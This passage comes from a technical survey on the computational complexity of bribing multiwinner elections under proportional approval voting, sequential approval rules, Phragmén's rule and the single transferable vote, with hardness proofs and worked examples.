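| b₁, b₂ | 56 | 55 |
| a₁, a₃ (an exact cover) | 54 | 55 |
| a₁, a₂ (both contain element 3) | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| a₃, b₁ (mixed) | 53 | 52 |

The single move creates a tie between the committees {b₁, b₂} and {a₁, a₃}, so the set of winning committees changes. Without an exact cover, every pair of sets would leave at least one element voter with two approved members and lose at least half a point, so one move wouldn't be enough. For added or removed approvals, the proof needs only one voter who approves b₁ alone.

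It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether changing even one approval would alter the result. Approximation does little to help, since any algorithm guaranteed to return less than twice the true number of changes would have to distinguish one change from two. The two committees in the example have no members in common, so one approval can make a completely different committee tie with the winner.

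As with constructive bribery, the natural argument for membership in NP fails, because checking that the result has changed seems to require finding the new winners. Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek leave the exact complexity open. They also don't try to compute the probability that random errors change a PAV result, though they did for approval voting, because even deciding whether any such error exists is hard.

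### Keeping candidates out

Yang studied a briber who wants to keep every candidate in a group off all winning committees. The results cover approval voting, satisfaction approval voting, net-satisfaction approval voting, Chamberlin–Courant approval voting and PAV. They don't cover limited voting, cumulative voting, STV, or versions of PAV that fill the seats one at a time.

The briber may pay to add single approvals, to delete single approvals, or to change whole ballots. In the three versions of whole-ballot bribery, the bribed voter may change the ballot in any way, only add approvals, or only remove them. Yang also allows a limit on how many approvals may change on one ballot, to model voters who won't stray far from their real opinions.

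| Rule | Adding or deleting single approvals | Changing ballots in any way |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | polynomial | NP-hard, even with one seat |
| Satisfaction and net-satisfaction approval voting | NP-hard, even with one seat | NP-hard, even with one seat |
| Chamberlin–Courant approval voting and PAV | hard with a budget of zero | hard with a budget of zero |

The hardness results for one seat require a briber who wants to keep out several candidates at once. For PAV, bribery is hard even when the briber wants to keep out only one. All five versions are W[1]-hard in the number of seats, even if every voter approves at most two candidates. The proof is the earlier one that uses the network and candidate p. With a budget of zero, the problem is to decide whether p is already excluded.

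This result is less informative about PAV than the other entries are about their rules. Under satisfaction approval voting, the winners are easy to find, and the hard part is choosing which approvals to change. Under PAV, finding the winners is already hard, and Yang's proof relies only on that difficulty. It leaves open how much difficulty bribery adds once a computer has found the winners, which is often feasible in elections of moderate size.

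### Few candidates

All the hard cases above involve many candidates. With m candidates, there are only 2ᵐ possible approval ballots. If voters who cast the same ballot also charge the same price, they are interchangeable, so the briber only has to decide how many voters should end up with each ballot.

For whole ballots at one unit each, let n(S) be the number of voters who approve exactly the set S before the bribe, and y(S) the number afterwards. Write h(j) for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j, with h(0) = 0. The briber picks a committee W that includes p and looks for whole numbers y(S), none of them negative, such that

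- the numbers y(S) add up to n, the number of voters;
- for every committee W′ without p, the sum over all S of y(S) × [h(|S ∩ W|) − h(|S ∩ W′|)] is at least 0;
- the sum over all S of max(0, n(S) − y(S)) is at most the budget B.

The second condition makes W score at least as high as every committee without p, so p belongs to a winning committee. If p must win outright, the sum must be greater than 0. The third condition counts the voters who give up their original ballot. Adding one variable per ballot type removes the maximum and makes this condition linear. The briber solves this integer program once for each committee that includes p.

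In the election with 100 voters, the only committee without p is the original one. Let W be the committee of a₁, a₂ and p, and consider its score minus the original committee's, multiplied by six to avoid fractions. A ballot for all of party A contributes −2 to this difference, and a ballot for p contributes +6. The difference starts at 80 × (−2) + 20 × 6 = −40, and each party A ballot changed to a ballot for p adds 8, so six bribes raise it to +8.

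With ten candidates and three seats, there are 1,024 ballot types, 36 committees that include p and 84 that don't. The briber solves 36 integer programs, one for each committee that includes p, and each program has 84 inequalities that compare that committee with the committees that don't. A larger electorate makes the numbers in the programs bigger but adds no variables. Lenstra's 1983 algorithm solves integer programs in polynomial time when the number of variables is fixed, so the bribery problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates.

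If the briber pays for each changed approval, the program needs a variable for every pair of ballots S and T, equal to the number of voters who switch from S to T. The cost per voter is the number of approvals changed. If approvals can only be added, ten candidates give 59,049 such pairs, including those where S and T are the same.

Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon prove that bribery by adding, deleting or moving approvals is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates when every change costs one unit. This holds for PAV and the five other approval rules they study. They extend the result to individual prices for adding and deleting, but not for moving. Their method requires computing in advance the lowest cost of making a given change on one ballot of a type, on two ballots, and so on. With moves, this cost depends on which other moves the briber has already made on the same ballots.

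*A Unifying Framework for Manipulation Problems* (Knop, Koutecký and Mnich, 2018) describes the same idea more generally. It represents an election by the number of voters of each type. A bribe moves voters between types, and it succeeds if the new numbers satisfy a winning condition. For committees, the condition is that at least one winning committee includes the preferred candidate. The paper doesn't discuss PAV by name, but PAV's winning condition has the required form.

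The framework measures a rule's complexity by the length of its winning condition. With ten candidates, a win under Borda scoring takes nine inequalities. Under the Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking that agrees best with the voters, every known description takes one inequality for each possible ranking, or 3,628,800. With three seats, PAV needs 84 inequalities for each of the 36 committees that include a given candidate, so it is much less complex than Kemeny by this measure. The framework also covers a defender who must be able to undo any attack up to a given cost, which the standard bribery problem does not.

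Grouping voters by ballot stops working when voters who cast the same ballot charge different prices. Knop, Koutecký and Mnich (2018), in *Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time*, instead give each voter a separate block of variables. The blocks all have the same structure, though each can have its own prices, and only a few constraints connect them. Such integer programs can be solved quickly when the blocks are small, however many there are. Their theorem covers many single-winner rules but not PAV. The case closest to PAV is Kemeny, where they guess the winning ranking and add an inequality for each rival ranking.

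The same approach works for PAV, though nobody seems to have published it. Each voter's block contains one variable for each of the 2ᵐ ballots, and exactly one of these variables equals 1. The cost of each variable is the price the voter charges for that ballot. The constraints connecting the blocks are the inequalities between committees from the first program. The size of a block and the number of connecting constraints depend only on the number of candidates and seats. Bribery under PAV is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates whatever the voters charge, including for moves with individual prices.

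The coalition problem needs a small change to the method. A briber who wants at least s seats for a set of candidates A tries every committee with at least s members from A, and compares each one with every committee that has fewer than s. A destructive briber can do the same with the committees that leave out the unwanted candidates.

These theorems give no useful guarantee even for ten candidates, because the worst-case running time grows at least exponentially with the number of ballot types, which doubles with each added candidate. Ordinary solvers may be much faster on real elections. Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon call for tests of this but report none.

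### Few voters

A small jury may choose from hundreds of candidates. With n voters, candidates can have at most 2ⁿ different sets of supporters, and candidates with the same supporters are interchangeable. Finding the PAV committee is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters, so when there are few voters, checking whether a bribe works is no longer the obstacle to finding one.

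If the briber may add approvals only for p, trying every set of voters to bribe is enough, whatever each voter charges.

Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon use the unanimity of PAV to handle the case in which the briber may add or move approvals for any candidate and every change costs one unit. A candidate whom all voters approve belongs to some winning committee, because swapping that candidate in for another member never lowers the score. A briber with a budget of n or more can therefore get p elected by buying an approval for p from every voter. A smaller budget allows fewer than n changes, so it is enough to consider n candidates of each type and try every combination of changes among them.

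If approvals may move only to p, the algorithm can also handle individual prices. Each ballot can give p at most one approval, so there are at most n moves. For each way a candidate's set of supporters could change, the algorithm keeps only the n candidates for whom that change is cheapest.

For the remaining cases, the paper proves only that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for each fixed number of voters, and the exponent in its running time may grow with that number.

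| What the briber pays for under PAV | Equal prices, few voters | Individual prices, few voters |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals added for p | fixed-parameter tractable | fixed-parameter tractable |
| Approvals added for anyone | fixed-parameter tractable | open |
| Approvals moved to p | fixed-parameter tractable | fixed-parameter tractable |
| Approvals moved to anyone | fixed-parameter tractable | open |
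| Approvals deleted | open | open |

The paper's overview of its results states that every case with equal prices is fixed-parameter tractable, but none of its theorems proves this for deletions under PAV. The unanimity argument doesn't help there because deleting approvals can't make p unanimous. The briber is therefore not limited to n changes, and the cheapest bribe may have to weaken many rivals. According to the paper, new proof techniques will probably show that the priced cases are fixed-parameter tractable.

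## Sequential approval rules: PAV seat by seat, greedy coverage and Phragmén's rule

Much of the proved hardness of bribery under PAV comes from the difficulty of finding the winners. Three related rules fill the seats one at a time, so a computer can find their winners quickly. Studying bribery under these rules helps show how much difficulty comes from choosing the bribe.

### Three ways to fill the seats in turn

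Sequential PAV gives each seat to the candidate who adds the most to the PAV score of the committee so far. A voter who already has j approved members on the committee therefore counts as 1/(j + 1) in the next round. The resulting committee has at least 63% of the best possible PAV score, and on party-list ballots the rule gives the same result as PAV.

Greedy approval voting gives each seat to the candidate approved by the most voters who have no approved candidate on the committee yet. It is the seat-by-seat version of the Chamberlin–Courant rule, and many papers call it GreedyCC.

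Edvard Phragmén's sequential rule makes voters share the cost of each elected candidate. All voters receive money at the same constant rate, and a seat costs one unit. As soon as a candidate's supporters hold one unit between them, they buy the seat and their balances return to zero.

In the election with 100 voters, sequential PAV gives party A all three seats. The table shows the scores in each round, with and without a bribe that moves six of party A's voters to p.

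| Round | Best party A candidate | p | Best party A candidate after six bribes | p after six bribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 74 | 26 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 37 | 26 |
| 3 | 26.67 | 20 | 24.67 | 26 |

As under PAV, p needs six bribes, because five only produce a tie for the last seat.

Phragmén's rule also requires six bribes. Without bribes, party A's voters buy seats at times 1/80, 2/80 and 3/80 (0.0375), before p's supporters can buy one at 1/20 (0.05). After six bribes, p's supporters buy their seat at 1/26 (0.0385), before party A's voters can buy a third at 3/74 (0.0405).

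Under greedy approval voting, p wins without any bribe. Once a₁ has the first seat, every party A voter has an approved candidate on the committee, so a₂ and a₃ score zero in the next round, while p scores 20.

### Adding approvals for p only

Bribery stays easy under these rules if the briber may only add approvals for p. Until p wins a seat, these approvals don't affect any other candidate's score, so the count runs as it would have without them.

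Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon build an algorithm on this fact. For each round, it runs the count up to that round and finds the cheapest set of approvals that would make p the winner there. It then picks the cheapest of these sets. If the purchased approvals elect p in an earlier round, the briber has still succeeded.

In the 100-voter election, candidate p needs 61 added approvals to win the first round of sequential PAV, 41 to win the second and 21 to win the third. The three numbers are the same under Phragmén's rule.

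The last round isn't always the cheapest one to win. Suppose greedy approval voting fills two seats, ten voters approve only x, nine others approve only y, and nobody approves p. After x wins, only y's nine supporters still count, so p can at best tie with y. To win a seat outright, p has to win the first round, which takes 11 approvals.

Under greedy approval voting, an added approval is worth one point if the voter approves none of the members elected so far, and nothing otherwise. The briber can therefore buy the cheapest approvals that add a point, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time whatever the voters charge. It also runs in polynomial time under sequential PAV if every approval costs one unit, because the briber can start with the voters who approve the fewest elected members.

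Under sequential PAV with individual prices, the briber has to weigh each voter's price against the points that voter would add. Suppose p needs one more point. One voter offers a full point for 9 units, and another, who already has one approved member, offers half a point for 4. The second offer costs less per point, but a briber who takes it first still needs the full point and pays 13 units instead of 9. Choosing the best combination is a knapsack problem, for which approximation schemes exist, so a briber can come within any chosen percentage of the lowest cost in polynomial time.

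Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon suspected that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, but left the question open. Nobody appears to have settled it since. Kusek and colleagues later returned to these bribery problems but considered only approval voting.

*On Strong NP-Completeness of Rational Problems* (Wojtczak, 2018) proved that knapsack problems with fractional weights and values remain NP-complete even when the numbers are small. That doesn't answer the question either, because here the values are limited to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the prices are whole numbers. If the prices are moderate, a table of the most points that each sum of money can buy gives the exact optimum.

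A table also works if there are few seats. With ten seats, every approval is worth a multiple of 1/2,520 of a point, so the table needs only 2,520 entries per point. Only elections with many seats and very large prices could be hard, so the open question has little practical importance.

### Which voters add the approvals

*Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same round-by-round method works for Phragmén's rule. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which local projects a city should fund. A committee election is the special case in which every project costs the same. For each round, the algorithm computes how much more money the supporters of a project p need to buy it, then adds the voters with the highest balances as supporters until the group can pay.

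Recruiting new voters who approve only p never takes more people than persuading existing voters to add p, because the new voters have not yet spent any money. In the election with 100 voters, p would need seven new supporters instead of 21 added approvals.

A campaign can't always choose whom it persuades, so Boehmer and colleagues also ask how many added approvals would guarantee that p wins, whichever voters they come from. For Phragmén's rule, deciding whether this number reaches a given value is coNP-complete. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of seats filled, because an algorithm can group voters who have the same balance in every round. The algorithms for the best and worst cases both took less than 20 seconds on 95% of the 551 real elections in the study.

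In these elections, under a rule that finishes with Phragmén's method, about 10% of the losing projects needed almost twice as many extra approvals with the worst choice of voters as with the best. But if random voters add the approvals, a project's chance of winning usually jumps from almost 0% to almost 100% over a narrow range of added approvals. An unlucky choice of voters is therefore a smaller risk than the gap between the worst and best cases suggests.

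### Helping a rival to win early

The method of guessing the round fails when the briber may change approvals for other candidates. Such a change can alter an early round, and every later round depends on who has already won. The following example has two seats, 100 voters and four candidates, x, y, d and p:

- 20 voters approve x and y, and 17 approve only x;
- 16 voters approve y and d, and 19 approve only d;
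- 28 voters approve only p.

Under sequential PAV, x and d win. Suppose the briber pays two of the voters who approve only x to approve y as well.

| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2, after x wins | Round 1 with the bribe | Round 2 with the bribe, after y wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 37 | elected | 37 | 26 |
| y | 36 | 26 | 38 | elected |
| d | 35 | 35 | 35 | 27 |
| p | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |

Adding two approvals for y gives p a seat without changing p's score. Sixteen of d's 35 supporters also approve y, so each of them counts only half toward d's score once y has won the first seat. If x had won that seat, all 35 would still have counted in full. A briber who added approvals only for p would need eight.

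The first round offers a cheaper route for other kinds of change too.

| What the briber pays for | Attacking d in round 2 | Changing the winner of round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Added approvals | 8, for p | 2, for y |
| Deleted approvals | 8, from d | 2, from x |
| Moved approvals | 4, from d to p | 1, from x to y |

Greedy approval voting and Phragmén's rule give the same winners and the same numbers. The bribe fails under PAV itself, because the briber gains from the order in which seats are filled and PAV chooses the whole committee at once. The committee of x and d scores 72 with or without the two approvals for y, and the committee of y and p scores only 66 with them.

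The result also depends on who adds the approvals for y. If two of p's own supporters add them under sequential PAV, their approvals of p count only half after y wins, and p and d tie at 27.

### Why even a rough answer is hard to compute

With one seat, all three rules elect the candidate with the most approvals, so whole-ballot bribery is NP-complete, as it is under approval voting. Boehmer and colleagues show that it remains NP-complete even if the briber may only pay supporters of the preferred candidate p to stop approving anyone else.

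With many seats, changing single approvals is also hard. Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the minimum bribery cost within a constant factor under sequential PAV or greedy approval voting. This holds for adding, deleting and moving approvals, even when every change costs one unit, except when approvals can be added only for p.

Allowing the briber to move approvals only to p doesn't help, because each move also takes an approval from a rival. In the example with x and y, moving two approvals from x to p makes y win the first round and p the second.

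Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2022), in *Robustness of Greedy Approval Rules*, study a related problem, and their proof shows clearly where the difficulty comes from. It again uses exact cover, with 3n elements and 3n sets of three, where each element belongs to three sets. For greedy approval voting, the election has 3n + 1 seats. The candidates are the sets, p and d, and the voters are as follows:

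- For each set, T voters approve only that set. For each pair of sets, T voters approve both.
- Another 2nT + 4nt voters approve both p and d.
- For each element, t voters approve d and the three sets that contain the element.
- Another n voters approve nobody.

T is much larger than t, and p wins a tie against d. Every set starts with 3nT + 3t supporters, more than p or d, so sets win the first n rounds. Each win reduces the number of supporters who still count for every other set by at least T. After n rounds, each remaining set has at most 2nT + 3t such supporters, fewer than p or d.

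At that point p has 2nT + 4nt supporters without an approved member. Candidate d has the same supporters, plus t more for every element that none of the n winning sets contains. So p wins the next seat only if those n sets contain all 3n elements, which makes them an exact cover. Once p or d wins, their shared supporters no longer count toward the other, and the remaining sets fill the remaining seats.

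Every set wins a seat whatever the briber does, so the briber can change only the order in which they win. The sets start tied, so one extra approval for each set in an exact cover, from the n voters with empty ballots, makes those sets win first. Finding the right n approvals therefore means finding an exact cover.

This construction also rules out approximation. If there is no exact cover, d leads p by at least t after n rounds. If t is larger than 100n, a briber who can add 100n approvals still can't close the gap. The same argument works for any factor in place of 100, provided T grows with t, so an algorithm with a guaranteed approximation factor would have to detect exact covers.

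The proof for sequential PAV uses the same idea with different group sizes. Under Phragmén's rule, the outcome depends on how much money d's supporters have left. Some of them also approve sets, and if the first n sets form an exact cover, all of these voters have just spent their money, so p's supporters can pay for a seat before d's can.

### When few people vote or stand

With few candidates, the briber can try every order in which the candidates might win. With ten candidates and three seats, 216 orders give p a seat. Under sequential PAV or greedy approval voting, each order leads to an integer program like the one for PAV, but with 24 inequalities instead of 84, one for each candidate who must lose in each round. Phragmén's rule doesn't fit this program, because a voter's balance depends on when earlier purchases happened, and those times aren't linear in the numbers of voters.

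Greedy approval voting is easier to handle than PAV when there are few voters. Once a candidate has won, another with exactly the same supporters adds nothing, so the useful winners depend only on which groups of supporters occur. The algorithm of Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon guesses which groups should occur after the bribe and uses a minimum-cost flow to find the cheapest way to produce them. Bribery by adding or deleting approvals is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters, even when each change has its own price. Whether this also holds for sequential PAV remains open.

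### How many changes alter the result

The 2022 paper also studies how many approvals must be added or removed to change the committee at all. In the construction above, the only possible change is that p replaces d, so the same proof covers this problem. Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek show that it is NP-complete for all three sequential rules, and their 2026 paper extends the result to moved approvals. Membership in NP is clear because the winners under these rules, unlike under PAV, are easy to compute.

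One approval can replace the whole committee. The 2026 paper gives an election for three seats with candidates a₁, a₂, a₃, b₁, b₂ and b₃. For each pair of an a-candidate and a b-candidate, one voter approves both, and a tenth voter approves nobody. Every candidate has three approvals, and ties go to the b-candidates.

Under sequential PAV, b₁ wins the first seat. Each a-candidate shares one supporter with b₁ and drops to 2.5 points, but b₂ and b₃ keep 3 points and win the other seats. If the tenth voter approves a₁, then a₁ wins first with 4 points, each b-candidate drops to 2.5 points, and a₂ and a₃ win the other seats.

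The exact ties in this election aren't essential. In the example with x and y, moving a single approval from x to y changes the committee from x and d to y and p, and no round has a tie.

The 2022 paper also tests how random errors affect the rules' results. For each setting, the researchers generated 200 elections with 100 candidates, 100 voters and ten seats. Voters approved about 10% or 30% of the candidates, and their ballots ranged from fairly similar to completely independent. The researchers then randomly added between 1% and 95% of the missing approvals, or removed the same share of existing ones, and compared the committees.

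Sequential PAV, Phragmén's rule and ordinary approval voting gave such similar results that their curves are often hard to tell apart, but greedy approval voting differed sharply. Committees changed more easily when ballots were more varied, and much more easily when voters approved 30% of the candidates instead of 10%.

The similarity is surprising because changing a single approval can replace only one member under approval voting, but the whole committee under the sequential rules. But even the smallest disturbance in the experiment was large. When voters approve 10% of the candidates, a level of 1% means adding about 90 approvals or removing about 10. The results therefore show how the rules perform when errors are spread across an election, and give little evidence about the effect of one well-chosen change. The researchers didn't compute the smallest number of changes for any election,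 because that problem is NP-complete.

In the elections Boehmer and colleagues studied, early rounds affected later ones. They tested the effect of having randomly chosen supporters of a losing project approve only that project. Under Phragmén's rule, 1,484 of 3,513 losing projects had at least an even chance of winning when some number of their supporters did this. Persuading more supporters sometimes reduced a project's chances, because withdrawing approvals from one rival can change an early round in favour of another.

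## The single transferable vote: why the cheapest bribe is hard to find

Under the single transferable vote (STV), as under other rules that fill seats one at a time, a small early change can alter every later round. STV voters rank the candidates, and many rounds remove a loser instead of seating a winner, so a briber can gain by influencing who drops out. Australia, Ireland and Malta use STV in national elections, and Scotland uses it for local councils. With one seat to fill, the rule is better known as instant-runoff or ranked-choice voting.

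### How the count works

Each ballot starts with a value of 1 and counts for the voter's first choice. A candidate who reaches the quota wins a seat. Most elections use the Droop quota, which for n ballots and k seats is the whole part of n/(k + 1), plus one. This is the smallest whole number of votes that k + 1 candidates can't all reach. The count then repeats two steps:

- If any candidates have a quota, the one with the most votes wins a seat. A winner with V votes needs only Q of them, where Q is the quota. Every ballot in the winner's pile therefore moves on with its value multiplied by the transfer value, (V − Q)/V.
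- If nobody has a quota, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and that candidate's ballots move on at their current value.

A ballot moves to the voter's next choice among the candidates still in the count, skipping anyone who already has a quota. If no such candidate remains, the ballot stops counting. Once only as many candidates are left as there are seats, they all win.

Blom, Ek and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in STV Margin Computation*, illustrate this with five candidates, three seats and 1,230 ballots:

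- 250 voters rank only A;
- 120 rank B, then A, then C;
- 400 rank C, then D;
- 110 rank C, then E, then D;
- 350 rank only E.

The quota is 308, because four candidates with 308 votes each would need 1,232 ballots.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 250 | 250 | 370 |
| B | 120 | 120 | 120 | out |
| C | 510 | seated | seated | seated |
| D | 0 | 202 | 202 | 202 |
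| E | 350 | 350 | seated | seated |
| Result | C wins a seat | E wins a seat | B drops out | A wins a seat |

C has 202 votes more than the quota, so the transfer value is 202/510, or about 0.396. All 510 of C's ballots go to D at that value, including the 110 that rank E second, because E has already reached the quota. D now has 202 votes. E's 42 surplus votes stop counting because E's supporters rank nobody else. No other candidate has reached the quota, so B is eliminated, and B's 120 ballots raise A's total from 250 to 370 votes.

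### The election with 100 voters

With 100 voters and three seats, the quota is 26. Party A's 80 voters put a₁ first on 27 ballots, a₂ on 27 and a₃ on 26, so all three candidates win in the first round.

Suppose the briber pays x of these voters to rank p first. The other 80 − x can fill two seats with 52 votes. Since they rank all three party candidates above p, their remaining 28 − x votes go to the third, a₃, against 20 + x for p. Four bribes produce a tie at 24, and a fifth gives p the seat by 25 votes to 23.

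Under the single non-transferable vote (SNTV), four bribes were enough, because a₁ and a₂ each kept one vote more than they needed. Under STV those votes pass to a₃. The party also no longer has to divide its support evenly. If 60 of its voters ranked a₁ first and 10 each ranked a₂ and a₃ first, p would win a seat under SNTV without any bribes but would need five bribes under STV.

If the briber pays one unit for each swap of neighbours on a ballot, and party A's voters all rank p last, moving p to the top of five ballots costs 15 units, but a bribe of 13 also works. The briber spends 12 units moving p to the top of four ballots that rank a₃ first, which produces the tie at 24. The briber then pays the last unit to a voter who ranks a₁, a₂, a₃, p to swap the last two. When a₁ wins a seat with 27 votes, each of a₁'s ballots passes on 1/27 of a vote. This ballot's fraction now goes to p, the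 next candidate without a quota, instead of a₃, and breaks the tie.

### Paying for somebody else's votes

A candidate can sometimes win more cheaply by buying votes for a rival. Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson (2024), in *Optimal Strategies in Ranked Choice Voting*, give an example from the 2020 race for San Francisco's District 7 supervisor, which had one seat. The table starts from the round with three candidates left.

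| | Three candidates left | After Nguyen drops out | If Melgar had dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engardio | 14,119 | 16,370 | 18,169 |
| Melgar | 11,652 | 18,561 | out |
| Nguyen | 10,855 | out | 16,563 |

Nguyen dropped out, and Melgar beat Engardio by 2,191 votes. Engardio would have needed 2,192 more first-choice votes to win. Engardio would also have won if Nguyen had received 798 more first-choice votes, because Melgar would then have dropped out and Engardio would have beaten Nguyen by 18,169 votes to 17,361.

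These figures are for added votes. A briber who changes existing ballots can also take votes away from Melgar. If 798 of Melgar's supporters rank Engardio first, Melgar falls one vote behind Nguyen and drops out, and Engardio wins. If the bribed voters rank Nguyen first instead, each bribe narrows the gap between Melgar and Nguyen by two votes, so 399 bribes are enough.

The same thing can happen with several seats. In the election with five candidates, D loses the last seat to A. A briber can win D the seat by paying 85 of A's supporters to rank D first, but needs only 66 if they rank B first instead. That leaves A with 184 votes, B with 186 and D with 202. A drops out, and A's remaining ballots stop counting because they name nobody else. B drops out next, so D takes the seat. This bribe fails if the briber pays too many voters. With 83 bribed voters, B has 203 votes, and D drops out instead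 of B.

Deshpande and colleagues prove that, in standard cases, helping such a spoiler is the most efficient way to add votes when the campaign knows every ballot. They found the same effect in a poll for the 2024 Republican presidential primary. If the poll had been exactly right, DeSantis or Ramaswamy could have overtaken Haley with fewer new votes by adding them for Christie instead of for themselves. If the poll is inexact, this plan may elect the spoiler or someone else. Only new ballots that rank a candidate first are sure not to harm that candidate.

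### When more support costs a seat

However, existing voters can harm a candidate by ranking that candidate higher. Suppose that Nguyen had received the 798 extra votes and so led Melgar by 11,653 to 11,652. Engardio would have won the seat. If two of Nguyen's supporters had then ranked Engardio first, Nguyen would have been eliminated instead of Melgar, and Melgar would have beaten Engardio.

STV is non-monotonic, meaning that a candidate can lose by moving up on some ballots. A briber who raises the preferred candidate p on another ballot may therefore undo a bribe that already worked, and so has to check the whole count again after each change. Under limited or cumulative voting, moving a vote from a rival to p never makes p lose a seat, so a briber can keep buying votes until p wins.

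Non-monotonicity also complicates destructive shift bribery, which Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski (2018) define in *Algorithms for Destructive Shift Bribery* as paying voters to move a disliked candidate down. Moving a winner up can't make them lose under a monotonic rule, but it can under STV. Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski suggest studying how a briber could exploit this, but leave the question open because moving a disliked candidate up has little in common with a real negative campaign.

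### Why a loser's votes don't show how close they came

STV produces a total for every candidate in every round, but these totals don't measure how close a loser came to winning. In District 7, Nguyen was eliminated when 797 votes behind Melgar, while Engardio finished 2,191 votes behind Melgar.

| | Votes behind Melgar at the end | Changed ballots needed to win |
|---|---|---|
| Engardio | 2,191 | 399 |
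| Nguyen | 797 | 804 |

If Nguyen had overtaken Melgar, Nguyen would still have lost to Engardio by 1,606 votes. To win, Nguyen needed 804 of Engardio's supporters to switch to Nguyen, which would also have put Nguyen seven votes ahead of Melgar. Both figures don't account for the candidates eliminated earlier, who may offer a way to win with fewer switched votes.

Each round's totals include only the ballots that candidates hold at that point. The ballots they get later depend on who else is eliminated or wins a seat, so a briber has to consider every way the count could go. For m candidates and k seats, Deshpande and colleagues find up to k × (m − 1)! × 2^(m−1) ways the count could go in which a particular candidate wins a seat. With ten candidates and three seats, that limit is more than 557 million. They show that the fewest added votes needed to produce a given one can be computed in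 polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from how many there are.

### One ballot is enough to make it hard

The oldest hardness result concerns a single voter. Endriss (2009), in *Complexity of Voting*, describes the problem of deciding whether the last voter, given everyone else's ballots, can cast one that makes a given candidate win. Bartholdi and Orlin (1991), in *Single transferable vote resists strategic voting*, proved that this problem is NP-complete under STV with one seat. Under plurality or Borda scoring, a voter can easily find such a ballot if one exists.

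Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, tested random and real elections. In almost all of them, a computer could easily find a ballot that would let one voter manipulate the result, or prove that none existed.

In *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* (2012), Xia used Bartholdi and Orlin's result to show that computing the margin of victory is NP-hard for one-seat STV. The proof starts with the n − 1 ballots that the last voter knows, at least one of which ranks candidate c first. It inserts a new candidate d just below c on each of them and adds n voters who rank d first. Candidate d is then ranked first on n of the 2n − 1 ballots and wins.

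A briber who can change only one ballot has to take it from d, who otherwise keeps a majority. This leaves d with n − 1 votes and the other candidates with n between them, so d reaches the last round and can lose there only to c. All n − 1 ballots from the original election rank c above d, so with the bribed ballot c wins by n votes to n − 1. Against any other candidate, d also gets the ballots that rank c first, and wins. The bribe therefore works only if the changed ballot gets c into the last round. Finding such a ballot is the last voter's problem in the original election.

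Deciding whether changing a single ballot would change the winner is therefore NP-complete. Xia's proof also covers constructive bribery, where the briber wants a particular candidate to win. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of two of the margin. By contrast, Xia found polynomial-time algorithms for the one-seat margin under approval voting and every rule that awards points by position.

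### How an order of elimination hides a puzzle

Xia's briber may rewrite the whole ballot. In *Complexity of Shift Bribery in Iterative Elections*, Maushagen, Neveling and colleagues (2018) proved that the one-seat problem is also NP-hard when the briber may only move p up, and when the briber may only move p down. If several candidates tie for the lowest total, their version of STV removes them all at once.

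The constructive proof uses exact cover again, with 3m elements and 3m sets of three, where each element belongs to three sets. The candidates are the elements, the sets and p. The voters are as follows:

- For each set, three voters rank that set first. Each of them ranks a different one of its elements second, and then all the other elements in numerical order.
- For each set, one more voter ranks the set first and p second.
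- For each element, four voters rank that element first and then the other elements in numerical order.
- Four voters rank p first.

Every candidate starts with four votes. The briber has m units and can bribe only voters who rank a set first and p second, each of whom charges one unit to swap the two. After m bribes, p has m + 4 votes and the m chosen sets have three each. Those sets are eliminated, and each set's three ballots transfer to its three elements, one ballot per element.

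Maushagen and colleagues give an example with six elements and six sets, two of which, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, together cover every element once. If the briber chooses these two, the count goes as follows:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Each element | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Each chosen set | 3 | out | out |
| Each of the other four sets | 4 | 4 | out |

Every element now has a fifth vote, so only the other four sets drop out in the second round. Four of their ballots go to p, who then has 10 votes, while each element has seven. All the elements then drop out together, and p wins.

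Now suppose the chosen sets were {1, 2, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. Element 3 belongs to neither, so it stays at four votes and drops out with the other sets. Its ballots go to element 1, which then has 14 votes against 10 for p. The remaining elements drop out next, and their ballots also go to element 1, which beats p by 42 votes to 10.

Each element therefore needs an extra vote to survive the second round, and it gets one only if a set containing it drops out in the first. With m bribes, the briber can save all 3m elements only by choosing m sets that don't overlap. The bribes buy votes for p, but they work by determining which sets drop out first.

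The destructive proof reverses this. Moving p below a set on a ballot saves that set from early elimination. The saved sets then keep ballots that would otherwise pass to their elements. A weak rival of p, w, outlasts the elements only if every element belongs to a saved set. It then collects the elements' ballots and eventually beats p.

### When few swaps, voters or candidates are involved

In the constructive proof, many voters charge more than the briber's whole budget. Zhou and Guo (2020), in *Parameterized Complexity of Shift Bribery in Iterative Elections*, showed that even if every swap costs one unit, both the constructive and destructive versions are still W[1]-hard in the number of swaps.

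Their proof starts from the problem of finding h points in a network with no line between any two of them. The points and the lines all become candidates. For each line, two voters rank its two ends first and second, in opposite orders, and the line itself third. The briber can afford h swaps, which can push h points out of the count early. If two of those points are joined, both voters for that line now count for the line's candidate, who survives long enough for p to drop out first. If no two are joined, every such voter's ballot counts for a point that is still in. The line candidates then drop out together, and the votes of their many other supporters make p the winner.

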